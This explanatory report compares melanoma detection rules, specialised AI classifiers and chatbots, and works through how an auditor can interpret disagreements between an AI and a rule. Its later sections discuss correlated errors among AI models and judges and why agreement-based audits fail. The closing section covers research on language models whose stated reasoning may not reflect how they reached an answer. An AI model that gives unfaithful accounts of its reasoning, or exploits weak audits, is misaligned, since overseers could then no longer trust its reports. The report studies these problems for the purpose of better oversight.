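The rules miss some kinds of melanoma, such as small ones, much more often than others. *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms* (Slowinska, Kaminska-Winciorek and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective study of 109 early melanomas from three Polish centres. Three dermatologists with 20 years of experience scored dermatoscope images of the melanomas on the seven-point checklist. Of the melanomas wider than 5 millimetres, 98% scored 3 or more, compared with 60% of the 50 that measured 5 millimetres or less.

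This was the dermoscopic checklist, which doesn't count diameter. The small melanomas scored lower because they had fewer of the signs it counts. For example, the dermatologists saw asymmetrical structures in 56% of the small melanomas and in at least 90% of the larger ones. Some of the gap may reflect how far the cancers had developed, since 49% of the larger melanomas had begun growing into the deeper skin, compared with 12% of the small ones.

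The 60% figure may be too high, because the study could include only melanomas that doctors had found. It also included no harmless moles, so it cannot show how many false alarms the checklist would raise for moles of this size. But a 2017 study of small melanomas, cited by Slowinska and colleagues, found a similar rate for the checklist, which caught 61%. Stolz's ABCD rule caught 43%, and pattern analysis, in which a dermatologist weighs up all the visible structures without calculating a score, caught 64%.

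Nodular melanoma makes up about 15% of cases, according to Caraviello and colleagues. Congdon and Davis note that it grows quickly, tends to stay symmetrical as it does, and kills more often than other types. Amelanotic melanoma has little or no pigment and is typically pink or red, so a doctor looking for several shades of brown may miss it. Desmoplastic melanoma, a rarer type that can resemble a scar, often lacks the ABCD signs too.

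The ABCDE criteria describe how most melanomas grow, spreading across the skin before growing down into it. They best fit superficial spreading melanoma, which accounts for about 70% of cases. Dermatologists have a separate list for nodular melanoma, called EFG, which Mevorach and colleagues give as elevated, firm and growing for more than a month. If one doctor applies ABCDE to a small, symmetrical nodular melanoma and misses it, a second doctor using the same criteria will probably miss it too, so repeating the check adds little protection.

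### A rule against an expert's impression

Dinnes and colleagues also compared studies in which doctors examined patients in person with the naked eye, to see whether they did better with a named rule than without one.

| Method | Sets of results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named rule | 21 | 78% (68–85%) | 93% (88–96%) |
| A version of ABCDE | 6 | 83% (75–88%) | 88% (64–97%) |

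Doctors who used a version of ABCDE caught slightly more melanomas and raised slightly more false alarms. The reviewers also compared overall accuracy using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity. The ratio for doctors with a named rule was 1.03 times the ratio for doctors without one, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 4.34. The data are therefore consistent with a rule greatly improving accuracy or considerably reducing it.

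These were mostly different doctors seeing different patients. Only one study compared the same approach with and without a rule. It used a new rule that its own researchers had devised, and sensitivity was higher without the rule. The studies also counted different things as a positive result, from a firm diagnosis of melanoma to a decision to remove the mole. Doctors who used no named rule had probably learned the ABCD criteria and may have applied them informally.

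The ABCDE rule did not outperform expert judgment, though formulas often did in the research that followed Meehl. Unlike those formulas, ABCDE still requires a doctor to judge whether a border is irregular and usually how many signs are enough.

Dinnes and colleagues suggest that experts may rely more on recognising patterns at a glance, and that rules may help less experienced doctors more. A study described by Harrington and colleagues provides some support for the second idea. Family doctors learned to use a dermatoscope with a rule called the Menzies method, and their rate of correct melanoma diagnosis rose from 63% to 76%, while a group without the training stayed at about 54%. But the doctors learned to use the instrument and the rule together, so it is unclear from this study how much the rule contributed.

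The figures for ABCDE also show that comparisons across studies can mislead. Doctors using ABCDE with the naked eye achieved 83% sensitivity and 88% specificity, while doctors using Stolz's rule with a dermatoscope achieved 85% and 72%. Earlier reviews found that dermoscopy improves accuracy, but taken at face value, these figures would mean that it hardly helps doctors find melanomas and makes them much worse at recognizing harmless moles. The patients in the dermoscopy studies may have had moles that were harder to diagnose.

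### Who applies the rule, and to what

Primary care doctors can get much worse results from ABCD than the Cochrane average. *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care* (Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in Spain and Italy in which primary care doctors took a one-day course. Half then examined patients with the naked eye, using the ABCD criteria, and caught 54% of skin cancers of all kinds. The others used a dermatoscope with a three-point checklist and caught 79%. Specificity was about 71% in both groups. Each group saw only six melanomas, so the trial provides little evidence about melanoma itself.

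Doctors may also ignore an accurate rule. Harrington and colleagues mention a Canadian rule for deciding which patients with head injuries need a scan. It had a sensitivity of 100% in tests, but introducing it did not reduce the number of scans, partly because doctors feared missing a serious injury.

Doctors also diagnose melanoma more accurately in person than from photographs. In the Cochrane review, the diagnostic odds ratio was more than eight times as high in person. In two of the studies, readers looked at photographs of lesions that doctors had removed in primary care, and they identified only 2 of 9 melanomas in one study and 6 of 29 in the other. In person, a doctor can ask about a mole's history, feel it, stretch the skin and compare the mole with the patient's others. The readers also knew that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have been less cautious.

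Photographs taken some time apart can show change that a single photograph cannot. Jones and colleagues describe an Australian study in which primary care doctors assessed 374 suspicious pigmented lesions, just over 30 of them melanomas. The doctors judged each lesion first with the naked eye and then with a dermatoscope, and finally took repeat images of those they were unsure about.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
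|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | 37.5% | 84.6% |
| Dermatoscope | 53.1% | 89.0% |
| Dermatoscope and repeat images | 71.9% | 86.6% |

The repeat images raised sensitivity by about as much as the dermatoscope had. An AI with only one photograph of the 4-millimetre mole lacks the information that repeat images provide, and so does the auditor. If the AI also receives the patient's answers about growth and itching, the auditor should apply the rule to those answers too.

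### AI systems built to read skin images

Most of the evidence on AI and melanoma concerns specialised image classifiers trained on large collections of skin images with known diagnoses. Many studies test them on old, carefully chosen images, which tends to overstate the AI's accuracy. Prospective studies are more informative because researchers recruit patients first and then record the AI's and the doctors' assessments.

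*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 prospective studies. On average, AI had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists using a dermatoscope. The difference was not statistically significant, and AI sensitivity ranged from 16% to 100% across individual results.

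A second review, published four months later, reported 75.7% sensitivity and 85.9% specificity for AI, and 77.3% and 79.3% for doctors with a dermatoscope (Diao, Zhu and Tang, 2026, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*). So AI catches slightly more melanomas than dermatologists in one review and slightly fewer in the other. But all ten studies in the second review's main analysis are also among the 11 in the earlier review. The remaining study supplied four of the earlier review's ten AI results. Whether AI has higher sensitivity may therefore depend on that one study and on how the reviewers calculated their averages.

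Comparisons on the same patients avoid much of this problem. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found three such comparisons, two of which tested two AI systems each. A larger German study also compared an AI with dermatologists on the same lesions. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues left out its AI results because the researchers had run the AI on the images afterwards. The review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports those results.

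| Study | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Dermatologist sensitivity | Dermatologist specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Austria, first AI | 50.9% | 94.0% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Australia and Austria, second AI | 16.4% | 98.3% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Canada, first AI | 88.1% | 78.8% | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| Canada, second AI | 83.1% | 75.3% | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| Germany, two centres | 81.6% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 72.1% |
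| Germany, eight hospitals | 92.1% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

In the first three studies, the dermatologists caught more melanomas and the AI systems raised fewer false alarms. The Canadian study exaggerates the difference in false alarms, because the researchers counted any recommendation to remove a mole as a diagnosis of melanoma. In the eight-hospital study, the AI caught more melanomas and the dermatologists raised fewer false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity was similar for both, at 79.7% for the AI and 78.1% for the dermatologists, so the main difference may be that the AI had a lower threshold for calling a mole melanoma.

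In the PROVE-AI study in the United States, researchers chose in advance a cut-point expected to catch 95% of melanomas. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, the AI caught 96.8% of the 95 melanomas but had a specificity of only 37.4%, or about 318 false alarms among the 508 other lesions. With a less cautious cut-point, the same AI would have raised fewer false alarms and probably missed more melanomas.

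The two-centre German study was the only one in either review to report sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists who could see the AI's output. Their specificity rose to 83.7%. Diao and colleagues give the dermatologists' sensitivity as 100%, but Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give it as 91.9%. The lower figure is almost exactly the average of 100% and 83.7%, so it may be a balanced accuracy that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues mistakenly recorded as sensitivity.

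In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed 1,230 lesions through a hospital department in north-west England that uses an AI called DERM. They compared the AI with dermatologists on 353 lesions that a pathologist had examined. The AI had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for the dermatologists. These figures cover all skin cancers, not just melanoma.

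The AI's lead in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because Earnshaw and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis that the dermatologist wrote on the request form. The dermatologists had been worried enough to have every one of these lesions removed or sampled, including the cancers counted as missed. The low specificities are also misleading, because most of the harmless lesions that were easy to recognise never reached a pathologist. Better evidence of the AI's weakness is that it named the exact diagnosis in only 29% of 318 biopsied lesions, compared with 62% for dermatologists.

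AI has a clearer lead over doctors who are not skin specialists. The review that reports the eight-hospital study cites earlier reviews in which AI averaged about 86% sensitivity and 78% specificity, compared with about 65% and 73% for generalists. Mevorach and colleagues found that an AI achieved 93.6% sensitivity and 70.4% specificity for malignant lesions, but they compared it with only one dermatologist and one non-expert, too few to establish how AI compares with either group as a whole.

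AI and dermatologists also tend to struggle with the same images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma was 90% on images that all the AI models had classified correctly and 53% on images that the models consistently got wrong. A study with many difficult images will therefore make both look less accurate, which is another reason not to compare an AI from one study with doctors from another.

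### General chatbots

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can also assess a photograph of a mole. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 100 close-up photographs, half of which showed malignant lesions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each caught 48% of the malignant lesions, and Grok 4 caught 52%. Gemini 3 correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions as benign, and the other two 82%.

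All three chatbots missed the same 20 malignant lesions. The researchers suspect that the chatbots recognise melanomas with obvious ABCD signs but overlook early ones, though they did not test that explanation. The chatbots received no information about the patient's age or whether the lesion had changed. Several other models, including newer ones, refused to give a diagnosis.

AI models still missed many melanomas when given dermatoscope images. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested three models in April 2026 on images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 16 of the melanomas, GPT-5.4 caught 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4. Gemini made no false alarms, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it called almost every image harmless.

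The way people use a model can matter as much as which model they choose. *Can Agents Distinguish Visually Hard-to-Separate Diseases in a Zero-Shot Setting?* (Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 509 dermatoscope images of melanomas and atypical moles, which are harmless but can look very similar to melanomas. A single query to Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer 66.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.6% when the model was used in three roles: one listed the evidence for melanoma, another listed the evidence for an atypical mole, and a third checked both lists against the image and decided. That was slightly above the 74.1% of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, though the difference could be due to chance.

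Developers replace these models every few months, so the figures apply to particular versions and are a poor guide to the next ones. But they show that a clinic can't assume a chatbot will match a specialised classifier just because both are AI.

### Does the AI outperform the rule?

The averages from Harrington and colleagues and from Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues can be applied to the same invented clinic, where 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas.

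| Method | Missed melanomas | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic ABCD rule | 7 or 8 | 266 |
| Dermoscopic seven-point checklist | 11 or 12 | 190 |
| Dermatologists with a dermatoscope | 11 | 235 |
| Specialised AI | 9 or 10 | 232 |

On these figures, the AI is no better than the rules. It falls between them, missing more melanomas than the ABCD rule and raising more false alarms than the checklist. But the figures come from different groups of patients, and Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues argue that older studies often included more obvious melanomas and easily recognised harmless moles. If so, the figures overstate the rules' accuracy, and the AI might do better than the rules on the same moles.

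The prospective studies show that some specialised classifiers perform about as well as dermatologists on dermatoscope images, but they don't directly show that AI beats a rule. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report results for dermatologists, AI, and dermatologists with an AI's help, but they don't describe any of these groups as following a named rule. Concluding that the AI outperforms the rule requires assuming that dermatologists outperform it too, and the Cochrane review found no clear evidence of that for naked-eye examination.

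AI seems most likely to outperform the rules when a general practitioner applies ABCD with the naked eye. In the Spanish and Italian trial, doctors using this method missed almost half of the skin cancers. A specialised AI would probably do better, but some of its advantage would come from the dermatoscope image. Doctors in the same trial who had a dermatoscope and a three-point checklist caught 79% of the cancers without AI.

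An AI has the most room to beat the rules on small melanomas, because the rules do badly on them. But the average results for AI don't separate melanomas by size, so they can't show whether it does better on a mole 4 millimetres across. To find out, researchers would have to test the AI and the rule on the same images and patient histories, set their cut-points so that both raise the same number of false alarms, and count the small melanomas each one misses.

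## What a disagreement between an AI and a rule tells an auditor

Without such a test, an auditor may have only the AI's and the rule's verdicts on a mole. When they differ, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The chance that it is the AI depends on how accurate each one is, how common melanoma is among the patients, and whether the AI and the rule tend to make the same mistakes.

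Suppose a specialist clinic examines 1,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. A doctor applies the dermoscopic ABCD rule with the average accuracy that Harrington and colleagues found, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%. An AI judges the same moles with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. The AI's figures are invented and are better than the averages from prospective studies, because the example concerns an AI that outperforms the rule.

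Suppose also that their errors are independent once the diagnosis is fixed. The rule then misses 15% of melanomas whether or not the AI has caught them, and it raises false alarms on 28% of harmless moles whatever the AI thinks of them. Of the 8 melanomas that the AI misses, the rule misses 15%, or 1.2. The same arithmetic gives the other combinations:

| AI's verdict | Rule's verdict | Melanomas | Harmless moles | Total |
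|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Suspicious | 78.2 | 37.8 | 116 |
| Melanoma | Benign | 13.8 | 97.2 | 111 |
| Benign | Suspicious | 6.8 | 214.2 | 221 |
| Benign | Benign | 1.2 | 550.8 | 552 |

On average across many clinics like this one, the AI and the rule disagree on 332 moles, and the AI is correct on 228 of them. An auditor who counted every disagreement as the AI's mistake would be wrong in more than two-thirds of these cases.

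### The two kinds of conflict

In 221 of the conflicts, the AI classifies the mole as benign and the rule flags it as suspicious. Only 6.8 of these moles are melanomas, or about one in 32. But the AI misses only 8 melanomas in all, so a perfect reviewer of these 221 moles would find most of its misses. The reviewer would also have to examine 214 harmless moles. That may be acceptable if a review takes a few minutes with a dermatoscope, but much less so if it requires cutting the mole out.

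In the other 111 conflicts, the AI calls the mole melanoma and the rule calls it benign. The 4-millimetre mole is one of these. In 97 of them the mole is harmless, so the rule is right about seven times out of eight. An auditor who looked only at these cases might give the rule a veto. But the veto would also clear about 14 melanomas that the AI had caught. The AI misses another 8 by itself, so the clinic would miss about 22 in total.

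The PROVE-AI study, reported in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023), provides a small real comparison, though with dermatologists in place of a rule. Dermatologists saw the AI's score for each of 603 lesions and said whether they would still take a biopsy. Every lesion was biopsied regardless of their answers. The dermatologists still wanted a biopsy for 42 lesions that the AI had scored below its cut-point, and 2 of these were melanomas. They would have skipped the biopsy for 24 lesions that the AI had flagged, and 3 of those were melanomas. These proportions, about 1 in 21 and 1 in 8, resemble those in the invented clinic, but with so few melanomas the resemblance could be due to chance.

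### Ways to combine the verdicts

A clinic with verdicts from both the AI and the rule can follow one of them, remove a mole only if both flag it, or remove it if either does. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call the last two policies by their usual names, "believe the negative" and "believe the positive".

| Policy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed melanomas | False alarms |
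|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 85% | 72% | 15 | 252 |
| Follow the AI | 92% | 85% | 8 | 135 |
| Remove if both flag | 78.2% | 95.8% | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| Remove if either flags | 98.8% | 61.2% | 1.2 | 349.2 |

Following the AI is better than following the rule here, because the AI misses fewer melanomas and raises fewer false alarms. Combining the two trades one kind of error for the other. A veto, which requires both to flag a case, spares 97 people a needless operation but misses 13.8 more melanomas. Acting on either flag prevents 6.8 misses but raises 214 more false alarms. Neither trade can be judged right or wrong until someone decides how many needless operations are acceptable to avoid one missed melanoma.

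### How likely a disputed mole is to be melanoma

An auditor can use likelihood ratios to work out the risk that a single disputed mole is melanoma. A test result's likelihood ratio is how often it occurs in melanomas divided by how often it occurs in harmless moles. The result multiplies the odds of melanoma by this ratio.

| Verdict | In melanomas | In harmless moles | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
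| AI: melanoma | 0.92 | 0.15 | 6.13 |
| AI: benign | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| Rule: suspicious | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.04 |
| Rule: benign | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.208 |

Before either verdict, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1/9. If the errors are independent, the auditor can multiply these odds by both ratios:

AI benign, rule suspicious: 1/9 × 0.094 × 3.04 = 0.032, a chance of 3.1%

AI melanoma, rule benign: 1/9 × 6.13 × 0.208 = 0.142, a chance of 12.4%

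(To turn odds into a chance, divide them by one plus the odds.) With the AI's verdict alone, the chance of melanoma would be 1.0% for a mole it calls benign and 40.5% for one it calls melanoma. The rule's opposing verdict adds information, because it triples the first risk and cuts the second by more than two-thirds. These figures don't settle whether it should change what the doctor does.

### When the rule should change the decision

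The risk of melanoma at which doctors biopsy a mole reflects how they weigh a missed melanoma against a needless biopsy. Marchetti and colleagues consider risk thresholds from 2% to 20% relevant for melanoma. A doctor who uses a 5% threshold treats one missed melanoma as being as bad as 19 needless biopsies.

A doctor might remove any mole with a melanoma risk of 5% or more. If the AI classifies a mole as melanoma, the risk is 40.5%, or 12.4% if the rule classifies it as benign, so the doctor removes it either way. If the AI classifies a mole as benign, the risk is 1.0%, or 3.1% if the rule classifies it as melanoma, so the doctor leaves it either way. The rule never changes the decision, so the clinic could skip it.

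At a threshold of 2%, the rule changes the decision when it flags a mole that the AI clears. Such a mole has a 3.1% risk of being melanoma, so the doctor should remove it. At a threshold of 15%, the rule changes the decision when it clears a mole that the AI flags, because the risk of 12.4% is too low to justify removal. Letting the rule veto the AI's flag is then the right policy, but only for someone who thinks a missed melanoma is less than about seven times as bad as a needless operation, since these moles include about seven harmless ones for every melanoma.

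*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a formula for comparing whole policies, called net benefit. With t as the threshold and n as the number of patients,

net benefit = melanomas caught / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

For the 1,000 moles, multiplied by 1,000 to make the numbers readable, the results are:

| Policy | Threshold 2% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 15% |
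|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 79.9 | 71.7 | 40.5 |
| Follow the AI | 89.2 | 84.9 | 68.2 |
| Remove if both flag | 77.4 | 76.2 | 71.5 |
| Remove if either flags | 91.7 | 80.4 | 37.2 |

A different policy is best in each column, and following the rule alone is never best. People who disagree about whether the rule should have a veto may therefore agree on every fact about the AI and differ only about how harmful a needless operation is. There is no single correct threshold. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* notes that each clinician's threshold varies with the patient.

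Referral has a lower threshold than removal. NICE based its recommendations for urgent cancer referrals on a risk of 3%, with some exceptions. A mole that the AI clears and the rule flags would barely qualify, with a risk of 3.1%, but the sensitivity and specificity figures are far too uncertain to support a decision that close.

The result also depends on how common melanoma is among the moles being checked. Suppose only 1% are melanomas, as might happen if a general practice checked everyone's moles, and both methods keep the sensitivity and specificity they had in the specialist clinic. A mole that the AI flags then has a 5.8% risk of being a melanoma, which falls to 1.3% if the rule clears it. For a doctor with a 5% threshold, the rule's veto now correctly changes the decision, although the same veto would be a mistake in the specialist clinic.

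The averages are also misleading for the 4-millimetre mole. In the PROVE-AI study, the AI flagged 20 of 22 melanomas between 3 and 6 millimetres across, along with about 139 harmless lesions of that size, so a flagged lesion had roughly a 13% chance of being melanoma. A rule that often misses small melanomas provides little reassurance when it classes a small mole as benign. If the rule caught only 60% of small melanomas, as the dermoscopic checklist did in the Polish study, and still cleared 72% of harmless moles, a benign verdict would multiply the odds of melanoma by 0.56, not 0.208. The chance would fall only to about 7%, still above a 5% threshold. This is a rough estimate from two different groups of patients, and the PROVE-AI lesions had all looked suspicious enough for a dermatologist to biopsy them, while an evenly brown, symmetrical mole might not.

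### When the AI and the rule make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the AI and the rule make errors independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, though real test results may be correlated. Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for the rule too.

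Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of cases that two readers both get wrong. They apply it to pairs of language models that accept the same false claim, but it holds for any two yes-or-no tests. If the AI misses a share p₁ of melanomas, the rule misses a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

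share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With p₁ = 0.08 and p₂ = 0.15, the formula gives these results for 100 melanomas:

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | AI's misses that the rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.8 of 8 |
| 0.21 | 3.2 | 4.8 of 8 |
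| 0.40 | 5.1 | 2.9 of 8 |
| 0.70 (the maximum) | 8.0 | 0 of 8 |

The rule has the same sensitivity in every row, but the share of the AI's misses that it catches falls from most to none. In the last row, every mole that the rule flags and the AI classifies as benign is a false alarm, so reviewing those moles would not uncover any of the AI's misses.

The value of 0.21 comes from real patients at eight German hospitals. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) reports how far the mistakes of an AI and of dermatologists overlapped. Of 653 melanomas, the AI caught 602, the dermatologists caught 479, and at least one of them caught 623. Both therefore missed 30, whereas independent errors would have produced about 14. The dermatologists caught 41% of the melanomas the AI missed (21 of 51), compared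 with 73% of all melanomas. Both also raised a false alarm on 85 of the 918 other lesions, against about 52 expected by chance. The correlation between their errors is about 0.21 for both melanomas and other lesions. These dermatologists were not scoring moles by a named rule, so the correlation for the ABCD rule could be higher or lower.

Size may explain some of the overlap. Among melanomas between 3 and 6 millimetres across, the AI caught 73% and the dermatologists 42%. Between 9 and 12 millimetres, the figures were 93% and 74%. If small melanomas are hard to detect by any method, misses will coincide even when the two methods have nothing else in common. Bad photographs can have the same effect, because a rule applied to a blurred image would also be less accurate. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* identified poor image quality as a main reason dermatologists struggled with the same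 images as the AI models.

If a correlation of 0.21 applied throughout the invented clinic, the number of conflicts would fall from 332 to about 267. Neither method would have become more accurate, and the number of melanomas that both missed would nearly triple, though an auditor might take the fall in conflicts as a good sign. The risk for a mole that the AI clears and the rule flags would also fall, from 3.1% to 2.5%, which is below NICE's 3%. The general reason, according to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, is that when two tests depend on each other positively, the second becomes less sensitive among the cases that the first has cleared.

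A weaker rule can therefore be a useful check on a stronger AI, but only as long as it makes different mistakes from the AI. Training the AI to copy the rule's verdicts removes that difference. An AI that copied them perfectly would never disagree with the rule, so it would pass every audit against it, even though it would miss 15 melanomas instead of 8 and raise 252 false alarms instead of 135.

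*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment in which people and neural networks identified everyday objects in distorted pictures. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with around 0.7 between two people or two networks. Adding a person's answer to a network's could therefore help more than adding a second network's, even when the person was less accurate. This held only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, and a much less accurate partner did not help. Steyvers and colleagues recommend making an AI's advice as independent of human judgment as possible.

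AI systems share many mistakes, which is a drawback of replacing the old rule with a second AI, even though the second AI would probably be more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, a pattern that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges had been independent.

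How many errors an AI and a rule share depends on their error rates as well as on how independent their errors are. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different developers' families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' error rates mattered about as much as the correlation. Similarly, in the clinic, a rule with a sensitivity of 95% would leave 1.6 melanomas missed by both at a correlation of 0.21, almost as few as the 1.2 that the existing rule would leave if its errors were fully independent.

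### Why counting conflicts is a poor audit

The simplest rule audit counts how often the AI departs from the rule and treats a high count as a warning. By this measure, an exact copy of the rule would do better than a perfect AI. In the invented clinic, the rule is wrong about 267 moles, so a perfect AI would disagree with it on all 267, while the copy would disagree on none.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove a general version of this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). Suppose several AIs are right about every case that the judge gets right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid. On yes-or-no questions, ranking them by agreement with the judge then reverses their order of accuracy. An AI that corrected 100 of the rule's 267 mistakes would look better than one that corrected them all, because it would disagree with the rule less often. Real AIs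 also make mistakes that the rule does not, so the order is rarely fully reversed. But Kim and colleagues found the same tendency when language models judged one another. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it could not give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

An AI can deteriorate substantially without a noticeable change in the number of conflicts. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 92% to 70%, perhaps because the clinic has bought a new camera. The AI now misses 30 melanomas instead of 8, but expected conflicts rise only from 332 to 347, because the 900 harmless moles produce most of them and the AI judges those as before. The count has a standard deviation of about 15 between groups of 1,000 moles, so nobody would notice the rise. The clinic would need more than 8,000 moles before the expected rise reached three standard deviations.

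The number of conflicts may not rise. If the AI had simply become more reluctant to flag moles, its specificity would probably have improved. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, the expected number is again 332.

Biopsy results would reveal the problem at once, since 30 misses among 100 melanomas is far more than chance would produce if the true average were 8. The clinic would not need to biopsy every mole, because the number of melanomas among the moles that the AI cleared and the rule flagged would rise from about 7 to 25 or 26. The clinic can therefore use the disagreements to choose which moles to examine, even though it can learn very little from how many there are.

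The rule can't replace many of those biopsies. Dorner and colleagues considered an evaluator who has a few true answers and unlimited verdicts from a judge, and combines them in the best possible way. If the judge is no more accurate than the AI it evaluates, it can reduce the number of true answers needed by at most half. In the invented clinic, their formula gives a reduction of only about 12%, so an auditor who needed 1,000 biopsy results to estimate the AI's overall accuracy would still need about 880 after adding the rule's verdicts on any number of other moles.

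### Right verdicts for other reasons

An auditor who compares reasons as well as verdicts will mark some cases as errors even though the AI and the rule agree and are both right. In the invented clinic, both are right in 629 cases. If the AI decided a tenth of those using features that the rule leaves out, an audit of its reasons would add 63 correct verdicts to the list of errors. The same audit could pass the 37.8 harmless moles that both flag, because an AI can cite an irregular border and several colours, as the rule requires, and still be wrong.

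Doctors would fail this kind of audit too. Harrington and colleagues compared the features used in 17 rules for examining skin with a dermatoscope. Multiple colours, the most common feature, appeared in 13 of them, asymmetry in 12 and streaks in 10. A doctor who followed one rule faithfully could give reasons that don't appear in another.

Experienced dermatologists also use signs that are hard to put in a checklist. In the PROVE-AI study, the dermatologists recorded why they wanted each biopsy and could give several reasons. For 124 lesions, one reason was that the mole was an "ugly duckling", meaning it looked unlike the patient's other moles. These lesions included 45 of the study's 95 melanomas. The ABCDE criteria don't include this sign, and a doctor can't see it in a close-up of a single mole. An auditor who rejected every reason outside the ABCDE criteria would have rejected one that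 dermatologists gave for almost half of the melanomas, though they often had other reasons.

The AI may also rely on a feature that the rule leaves out for good reason, such as a pen mark around the mole. The rule also leaves out ugly ducklings (moles that look unlike the patient's others), so an auditor can't use it to tell which of the two is a good reason for a verdict. The auditor would have to check how often moles with that feature turned out to be melanoma, and whether the AI's verdict changes when someone removes the mark from the image.

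Auditing an AI's reasons is in some tension with using the rule as an independent check. An AI that looks at the same features as the rule is likely to miss the same things, so requiring familiar reasons may make its disagreements with the rule less informative. But different reasons do not guarantee different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared language models' answers with what simple classifiers could read from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were at least as correlated from one model to another as the errors in the answers.

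## Whether stated reasoning shows how an AI decided

An auditor who compares an AI's reasons with a rule usually has only the reasons the AI wrote down. A language model might flag the 4-millimetre mole and write that it noticed an irregular structure at the edge. If that structure did not influence the verdict, checking the stated reason against the ABCDE criteria will not help the auditor predict how the AI will judge the next mole.

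Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. A model can make the right diagnosis and give a false account of how it got there, even if the reasoning in that account is medically sound. People have a similar problem. The senior dermatologists who recognised melanomas on Rigel's slides often couldn't explain how they did it.

Nobody can judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation. Researchers instead change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

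### Removing a fact that the model cites

If a model writes that it relied on a certain fact, removing the fact should sometimes change its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried this on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five steps of reasoning, and each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Their main measure was

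causal density = the average, over all questions, of (steps whose removal changed the answer ÷ steps given)

It was about 0.10 for all three models, so removing a cited fact changed the answer only about one time in ten.

That is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem, because a fact can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in certain white blood cells. A doctor could honestly cite all of these as signs of Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and still make the same diagnosis without the silver hair. Similarly, a mole with four warning signs would still be suspicious with three. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

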